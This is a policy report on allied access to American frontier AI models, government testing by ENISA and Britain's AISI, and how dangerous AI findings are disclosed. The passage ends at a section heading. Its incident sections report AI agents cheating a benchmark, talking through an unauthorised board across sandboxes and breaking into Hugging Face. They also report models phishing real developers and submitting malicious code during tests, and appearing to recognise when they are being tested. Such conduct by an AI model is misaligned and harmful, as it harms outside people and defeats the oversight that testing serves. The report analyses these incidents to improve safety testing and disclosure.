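European Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access to the model (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. In early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

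On 12 June, ENISA lost the prospect of testing Mythos soon. The talks continued, and the Commission confirmed that a meeting arranged before the order would go ahead on 18 June. The Next Web later listed ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off "with no notice", which doesn't fit the official's statement.

"ENISA has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it," Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was a little over 100 days after the offer, and the export order was in force for only 18 of those days.

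It is unclear how much of the remaining delay Washington caused. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says the parties argued for months over the nature and scope of the access. But Mythos 5 also stayed limited to approved American organisations after the controls ended. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners, though the White House described participation as voluntary. Lifting an export order therefore doesn't automatically restore an ally's access, and the ally may not be able to tell whether the company or the government is causing the delay.

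OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA already had access to an earlier OpenAI cyber model, so the two had probably settled the security terms. By then, American policy evidently didn't rule out quick access for a European agency.

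ENISA's access to Mythos has three limits that affect what it can learn:

- It covers Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1, which Britain's AISI reportedly didn't get either.
- It is for defensive use only. Depending on the exact terms, ENISA may be able to measure how well the model finds flaws in European software but not how much it would help someone attack a power station.
- Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing. A version with more safeguards would look less dangerous, and a reader of the results would need to know that.

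The Commission gained the legal power to demand access in August, but it hasn't said whether this influenced Anthropic. If the American order had still been in force, a European demand could have required the company to give access that American law forbade.

### "Trusted partners" and European models

The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give others access to advanced American models for cyber defence, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies. This choice matters for evaluation because a scheme for companies could admit a German bank but exclude the German government's testers.

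In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The reported discussions of the scheme were about who could use the models, with no mention of sharing test results. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

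Other Europeans concluded that they needed their own AI models. French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, the French AI developer. The German Marshall Fund considers full independence unrealistic and expects Europe to move national security data to European systems while businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency had already announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one.

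A strong European model would protect Europeans from losing a tool overnight, but it would do much less for evaluation. If criminals use an American model against a Dutch port, the Dutch need to know what that model can do, and they can't learn that by testing Mistral's. European developers could still help indirectly, by training engineers to test frontier models and by giving Europe something to offer in return for access.

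The Fund also points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential parts of the chip industry, so American controls on AI won't work well without these allies' help. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle export disputes before they cause a cut-off.

Such a group could start with a standing exemption for allied testing institutes. The letter of 26 June shows that Commerce can exempt organisations by name, along with their foreign staff, within two weeks of a ban. If a similar annex already listed AISI, ENISA and their counterparts, the next order could stop foreign customers from using a model while still letting allied governments test it.

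## Britain's AI Security Institute and American models: joint tests, a hold and a reversal

In September 2026, reporters revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI had been testing unreleased American models for more than two years. Anthropic seems to have complied. An exemption from export control would not have helped AISI, because the White House had only made a request.

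### The 2024 agreement and two joint tests

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Their institutes were to develop common test methods, share information and carry out at least one joint test. The memorandum was a political promise between governments and gave neither institute a right of access to any company's models. The American institute got its access from separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The British institute also relied on companies' consent.

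In June 2024 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how both institutes tested an upgraded version that autumn. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they then published the results together.

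Their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), came out four weeks after the model did. It includes the American team's instructions to its automated grader, which another laboratory would need to repeat the safeguard tests. However, only the American results on biology were published, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The British institute may have thought its own were too dangerous to publish. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, considered even the published findings on biology and safeguards alarming.

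The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way before its release in December 2024. They looked at hacking, biology and software development, and compared o1 with four earlier models to see what it added. They did not test safeguards this time. NIST reported that OpenAI received the findings before launch.

Calling these tests "joint" is a slight overstatement. Two teams that run different tests check more between them, but they learn little about whether either would have got the same scores on the other's tests.

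In 2025 the institutes each tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, under separate agreements with the company. Anthropic said the tests helped it strengthen the filters before release. Testing after launch can still find weaknesses in the filters, but by then the public can already use the model.

### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

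AISI's best-known evaluation is of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In the first, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

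The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the attacker has to chain many steps together. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

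Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result shows that the model can complete the task but not how reliably. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The model was still improving when it reached the cap, so an attacker who paid for more tokens would probably do better.

Other features of the test made the model look more dangerous than it might be in practice. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It would not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

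Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the test didn't show what it could do to the machinery and offered little reassurance to, for example, a water company.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Luck could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones", because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first successes on "Cooling Tower" make luck less likely. A tester who had seen only the first version would have given water companies information that was soon out of date.

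Only a few organisations could use Mythos Preview, but anyone could read these scores and the warnings about their limits. A bank in Nairobi or a ministry in Warsaw needed no security clearance or agreement to learn roughly what the model could do. They would learn less from the NSA's benchmark because it is classified.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone could buy Fable, but Mythos went only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

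Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations did get it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

AISI could still test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but that is a poor substitute. According to the technology site tbreak (2026), Fable's safeguards let it find flaws in source code but stop it from writing exploits or doing penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points). An attack on "The Last Ones" requires the skills they block. If Fable failed, AISI would learn that the safeguards had worked in that test, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them.

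OpenAI behaved differently in the same week. AISI tested its GPT-6 Astra before the public release on 3 September.

On 24 September, Politico reported the White House's request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates American cyber security policy. President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York two days before Politico's report.

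A senior American official told Politico that this was because Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model".

If that was the policy for every model, officials must have either tested Astra before AISI did or applied the policy unevenly.

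The order of events is also uncertain. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the White House's decision prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request. Nobody has published the date of the officials' request, so Anthropic may have acted on it, anticipated it or decided independently. The company said at the launch that it was working with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible", which suggests that the government had some say from the start.

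The request probably affected other models too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to three models that the companies released on 22 September, and describes Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

| Model | Release | Did AISI test it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Yes, alongside the American institute |
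| o1 | December 2024 | Yes, alongside the American institute |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes, including attempts to break their safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Apparently not |

The British response was mild. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged earlier in September that the institute didn't have Anthropic's latest model, and said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". The Cabinet Office pointed to the Astra test as evidence that cooperation continued. AISI depends on goodwill, so it has little to gain from quarrelling publicly with those who provide it.

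### What the October reversal settled

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

Accounts of the reversal differ. Butcher writes that the administration "reinstated" AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports only that developers can now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The second account is more likely to be accurate, because the White House never provided the access itself, and companies still have to send their models once it stops objecting.

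Neither account names a model that AISI has received since. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, could help identify one because they often list the outside organisations that tested a model before launch. Finding AISI listed for a restricted model like Mythos would be much stronger evidence that the old arrangement is back than finding it listed for a public one.

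### Why the alliance didn't protect access

Britain is in NATO, the Five Eyes and AUKUS with the United States, but none of the three gave AISI a right to see unreleased commercial models. AISI sees these models because the companies that own them agree to it.

The 2024 memorandum didn't protect Britain's access either. It covered cooperation between two institutes, but the request came from a White House office and went to two companies, so officials could cut Britain off without breaking a promise to it.

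They didn't need a law to do it. Anthropic had already been through the June export order and, according to Constantin, had needed government approval for its lists of partners since then. A developer in that position has good reason to treat a request almost as an instruction. This is an inference, since neither company has explained its decision, and it fits Anthropic's behaviour better than OpenAI's.

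Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and can see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, although no American official is reported to have given that reason.

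The reversal is some evidence against McBride's forecast. In June the White House gave Britain "zero chance" of an exception to the export order. In October it reversed its position 17 days after the request became public. The alliance may have helped, because a British minister can get a hearing in Washington that a Kenyan minister might not. But the administration hasn't explained the change, and a privilege that depends on a minister's lobbying could disappear again with the next model.

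### Would a few weeks' delay matter?

The United States has a stronger case for getting access to new models first than British officials may think. The developers are American, and attackers who obtain a new model are likely to use it against American networks. If US officials need three weeks to repair government systems, they have a reason to limit who has the model during that time.

That reason applies much better to foreign customers than to foreign testers. AISI doesn't sell the model or deploy it in British companies. Its testing would endanger American systems only if someone stole the model or the test results from AISI, and a thief could target the developer instead. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from taking their models. If AISI runs its tests on the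 developer's servers, it has no copy of the weights that could be stolen.

The harm from delaying AISI's access to a model depends mostly on whether the launch is delayed too. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 5 April. If both governments get it on 1 March, each has 35 days to test it. If American officials first take the 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI has five. It could repeat its standard tests in five days, but it would struggle to find a new kind of jailbreak, and the developer would have almost no time to fix one.

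If the developer postpones the launch until AISI has also had its 30 days, the delay reduces safety very little. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. That is growth of about 15% in four weeks, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend, so the true figure may be higher. But companies compete on release dates, and few would hold back a finished model for a month to suit a foreign institute.

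Going without British tests also does less harm when a model is restricted. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a flaw in its safeguards threatened fewer people than a flaw in Fable's would. But Britain had no test results of its own to guide its hospitals and power companies, and attackers might soon have had a similar model.

So a few weeks matter far more just before a launch than after a long testing period. The US government could get nearly everything it says it wants by letting both governments test at the same time and asking AISI to keep its findings private until American officials had fixed their systems.

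### What a second tester adds

The basic argument for a second tester is that two teams are more likely to find a serious flaw than one. Suppose American testers have a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw and British testers have a 60% chance. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one team finds it is 88%. Real teams aren't independent. The second team adds much less if both start from the same list of published jailbreaks, and it adds most when it has different tools, staff and ideas about what could go wrong.

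Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, "America first" can give the less well-equipped team the most time to test.

Clear public examples of one institute catching a danger the other missed are hard to find. Anthropic credited its 2025 findings to the collaboration as a whole. In the network's first exercise, other institutes helped find out why Singapore's maths score was wrong, but that was a testing error rather than a missed danger.

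Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the US government, AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Their method was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, and the earlier testers may already have known of something like it, but the report that alarmed Washington still came from another team using its own approach.

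The lack of examples of one government finding flaws that another missed is only weak evidence that a second government tester is useless. Developers usually fix such flaws before launch and have little reason to announce which government overlooked them. The institutes could settle the question by publishing, once the flaws are fixed, how many each team found alone and how many both found. If both teams found the same 18 of 20 flaws, Britain could reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

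### A treaty, a law or a trade

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain has a few ways to make its access to American models more reliable, but the US government could obstruct all of them.

| Option | What Britain would gain | What it would need from Washington |
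|---|---|---|
| Treaty right | A formal promise that outlasts one administration | Agreement, probably Senate approval, and a new law if companies are to be compelled |
| British law | Power to keep untested models off the British market | No consent to the law itself, but no export order that stops companies from complying |
| Reciprocal testing | Access in return for results, methods and staff time | A decision by officials, which they can reverse |

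The American government can't guarantee Britain early access by treaty, even though a treaty sounds like the most secure option, because it has no right to early access itself. Under the June order, developers grant it voluntarily. A more realistic treaty would promise that no American export order or request to a developer would apply to AISI's tests. This asks for less, but the current administration has shown no interest in giving up its power to interfere.

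Without American approval, Parliament could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. A company that refused would lose its British customers, which gives Britain real influence over a model like Fable but almost none over Mythos 5.1, which had no British customers at launch. The Commerce Department could also forbid the test if it treats remote use of a model as an export, as it did in June. The company would then probably delay its British launch, and British users would have to wait for the model.

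The EU's experience also suggests some caution. By the second week of September, ENISA did not have access to Mythos 5.1, despite the Commission's new power to demand access. This isn't a full test of the law, because the power belongs to the AI Office and there is no public sign that the office has used it on this model.

British politicians are moving towards regulation, although not yet towards compulsory testing. In September a parliamentary committee summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* reports (Koopman, 2026). In October Narayan was preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Butcher writes that they would make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches, which would tell the government about failures after they happen.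 Burnham has also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

Reciprocal testing is in theory the weakest option, but it is probably the easiest to get. Britain has few frontier developers whose models it could offer in exchange, but it can offer AISI's cyber ranges, staff and several years of results. The institutes already worked roughly this way in 2024. A renewed deal could give both teams a model on the same day and have AISI send its findings to Washington first. Britain would need terms that let it warn Canada or Germany about flaws its own testers found.

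## Three dangerous discoveries of 2026: who was told, and how

Three times in 2026, AI developers or testers learned something that people in other countries needed to know. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, models that AISI was testing tried to attack real software developers. By December, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

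The public heard about both July incidents within about two weeks. The companies told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses, and the news then reached Britain through classified channels. The details are still secret. In the table, "unknown" means the public accounts don't establish the date.

| | Hugging Face break-in | AISI's test | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event or discovery | 7–13 July | 25–28 July | "Recent months", exact dates withheld |
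| Home government learned | Unknown | By 4 August, since AISI is part of the government | Before 2 December, exact date withheld |
| Allied governments learned | Unknown | Unknown | Britain by 3 December, exact date unknown |
| Public learned | 21 July | 4 August | 2 December, without details |
| Investigators published causes | Late August | October | Not published |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

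OpenAI was testing the agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

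OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 26 August the company acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It is unclear when it first noticed the attack or told the US government.

According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigation in August found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. Storing the answers somewhere safer helps against agents that want the answers, but does little to stop agents that want to understand the scoring. A tester in Tokyo or Ottawa who acted on the July account might have spent five weeks on the wrong safeguard.

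Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI defined the week they examined and could redact the report, although METR wrote that, apart from redactions it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation corrected the first explanation, but a longer one could have covered more of what the agents did before and after that week.

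There is no public sign that OpenAI or the US government warned any ally before 21 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says the incident was reportable under the Act. The AI Office in Brussels may therefore have a confidential report, but whether OpenAI sent one is not public.

### AISI's test of Mythos 5

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI began its own test, which went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out how much the models could help an attacker. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet.

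AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The Record reported that one agent invented online identities, sent phishing emails to developers and submitted malicious code to a real software project. The developer who received the code rejected it, and AISI knows of no harm.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the other model involved was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't conclude that Mythos is more dangerous without knowing how many attempts each model made.

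The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the last of these actions, even though the accident was embarrassing and AISI depends on the goodwill of the two developers whose models it named. It also described its remedies, which included live monitoring, finer control over which parts of the internet a model can reach, and a scan of about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. A Korean or Kenyan institute could have checked its own tests against that list the next day without a security clearance.

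AISI also advised organisations to check contributions from outsiders more carefully, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. That advice was useful to software maintainers in any country.

In August AISI couldn't tell when the models had understood that their targets were real. It returned to the question in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply confused about whether it was in a game. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved or just become more suspicious.

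Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both findings would help another government's testers design a better experiment without helping a criminal break into anything.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The count later rose to four. Anthropic said that all four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a misconfiguration had left it connected. So in two weeks, three organisations disclosed that models had attacked real targets during hacking tests.

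### The weaknesses in cryptography

Public-key cryptography protects web traffic, bank connections and software updates. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography. They reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

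Anthropic doesn't treat all such research this way. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which the company published in July. The attacks didn't affect any system in use, because one algorithm was a proposed future standard and the other was a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic seems to go to the government first when a discovery leaves someone with systems to repair, and otherwise to publish.

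Officials had known for some time that trouble was coming. According to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies began talking with the NSA and CAISI in the summer about their models' unexpectedly fast progress. Google was less involved. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It isn't clear whether they had found the specific weaknesses by then.

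According to the same report, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But it didn't say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

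The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and a company that stops looking for attacks has fewer that can be stolen. But a pause by American companies wouldn't stop anyone else from searching, and defenders would know less about which encryption to replace. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts have argued that controls on the research would hurt national security. A pause would also leave the United States with less to tell its allies.

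### How the warning reached Britain

On 2 December the NSA told operators of America's most sensitive networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Its seven-page advisory tells administrators to list every algorithm they use and replace outdated ones. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor the press release identifies the affected algorithms, the companies or the finding. The same day, the NSA and two other American agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

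Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse called the discovery new and "valid" but wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details weren't public were "for NSA".

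This is the clearest public case of an intelligence partnership passing a dangerous finding from frontier models to an ally. Originator control would explain his answers. It is less clear how much Britain received, because "valid" could mean either that British mathematicians had checked the attack or that they trusted colleagues who had.

*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies joined the call for faster upgrades. An agency can support that advice without seeing the mathematics, so this doesn't show that Australia got the details. Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites, did get a briefing, although its chief executive wrote that he couldn't share everything yet.

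European governments may have received something too, but there is no public evidence of it. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European cyber security officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their own security. French and British banks use much the same cryptography, but if the French government asked the British government what was wrong with it, the British would have to refuse or ask the US government first.

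France could look for the weaknesses itself, as Britain could look for the flaw in the water-plant example. But it would need either very good mathematicians and some luck, or a model as capable as the unreleased American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are sensible for customers in general, but they also block the easiest way for an ally to check the warning.

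Outsiders can't work out from the public record how fast they should replace their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may be more exposed to skilled attackers or able to move faster than a hospital can, or one side may have misjudged the danger.

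The vague warning and mixed messages left even cyber security experts struggling to judge the threat and contributed to a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies and the White House issued their coordinated statements on 5 December partly to calm people down.

### The American reporting rule of 9 October

Two months before the cryptography warning, the United States began requiring AI companies to report security incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, announced the rule in a statement to Axios. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Yicai's *特朗普政府要求AI公司在发生安全事件后立即上报* (2026) adds that they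 must report to the government immediately and put things right for the affected organisations, and that the task force oversees compliance.

The case behind the rule involved one of Anthropic's test models, which had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, but had informed the US government in late September, according to Yicai. If both dates are right, the department heard at least a week after another part of the government did.

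The task force's statement included no penalties, and the public accounts don't define a security incident or name the office that receives the reports. The European rules are much more specific about what counts as serious and how many days a developer has to report it.

How the rule would apply to the three discoveries is partly guesswork:

- The Hugging Face break-in would clearly count, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.
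- AISI's incident also involved an American company's models. On a literal reading, Anthropic would have to tell Washington what had happened in a British government test, possibly before Britain had decided whether to share it.
- The cryptographic weaknesses might not count. Nobody attacked anything, so the rule could miss the discovery that alarmed the government most. The companies reported it anyway.

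Neither account of the rule mentions allies. The government could pass reports on, but if it classified one, it would have to make a disclosure decision before an ally could see it. The developer could also tell AISI or the AI Office directly, but a request from the White House might be enough to stop it, as with early access to models in September.

### What has to stay secret until the repair

A fact about a dangerous discovery should stay secret for as long as it would let an attacker do something new before defenders can fix the problem. Most facts about the two July incidents wouldn't give an attacker that advantage. They concern how the testers set up the experiment, what the testers failed to notice and why the models behaved as they did.

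| | Hold back until the repair | Publish at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The flaws that let the agents in | Agents in separate sandboxes found a way to communicate; how long it took anyone to stop them |
| AISI's test | The malicious code, and the targets' names for their privacy | Which safeguards were off, how much internet access the models had, and the lack of live monitoring |
| Cryptography | The mathematics and the methods | Roughly how long the companies took to report, and what they changed afterwards |

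The July incidents also show how a delay can shorten the warning other testers get. The week that METR examined ended on 13 July. If OpenAI had noticed by then and sent other testers a short notice the next day, AISI would have had eleven days' warning before its own test instead of four. AISI might still have run the test, because it wanted the models to have internet access, but it would have had a good reason to watch them live. It decided to do that only after its own incident.

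Developers have some good reasons not to publish causes immediately. First explanations are often wrong, as OpenAI's account of its agents' motives seems to have been. A developer facing lawsuits will also hesitate to explain its mistakes. And a detailed description of how testers caught a model could end up in the next model's training data, and that model might learn to hide the same signs. These are reasons to mark early explanations as provisional and to leave out the monitoring software's exact instructions, but they don't justify withholding the fact that a sandbox leaked.

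Cryptography is harder because the repair takes years. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw in days and then publish the details. When an encryption algorithm is broken, every bank, ministry and phone maker has to replace it, and some of Britain's most important systems may take until 2030. Replacing the algorithm doesn't protect old messages, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A flaw kept secret until the damage is repaired could therefore stay secret for a very long time.

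The hardest decision is whether to disclose the names of the affected algorithms. Defenders could use them to decide what to replace first. But an attacker who knows which algorithm is weak also knows where to search, and capable AI models make searching much easier. Withholding the names for now is defensible, especially since defenders have a rough substitute. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography.

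It's harder to see why the companies withheld all their dates. An exact date might reveal which model made the discovery, and so how difficult the discovery was. But saying they had told the government within, for example, two weeks would reveal very little and let outsiders judge whether "promptly" was fair.

### Does any alliance body receive such reports routinely?

No existing body appears to have a reliable way to share dangerous AI findings among allies. NATO's Data and AI Review Board can't require members to submit records of failures. The Five Eyes can share a secret finding, as the NCSC's case shows, but that was one disclosure, and no public rule obliges the United States to make the next one. AISI coordinates the network of national institutes, but there is no public sign that it warned the other members before 4 August, or that the network has a procedure for doing so. The EU's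 AI Office receives reports by law, but it is a regulator and can't easily pass them to Britain.

The AI Incident Database is open to every country and lists AISI's accident. But a public register can only contain what someone has already made public, and it has no way to handle a flaw that still needs fixing.

A shared system would need a threshold for reporting, because no foreign institute could read a report on every incident. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that, by one account, there have been tens of thousands of incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in. Allies could start with cases in which a model reached a real outside target or got past a safeguard that other testers also use. All three organisations' testing accidents in July would have qualified.

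The network of institutes would be a better channel for these notices than NATO or the Five Eyes. Its members run the same kinds of test, so they are the most likely to repeat one another's mistakes. NATO allies already exchange reports of aircraft accidents for a similar reason. A notice wouldn't need classification if it left out the details of any unrepaired flaw, which could go separately to the company or agency that has to fix it.

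## Older safety secrets: munitions, aircraft, nuclear weapons and wartime patents

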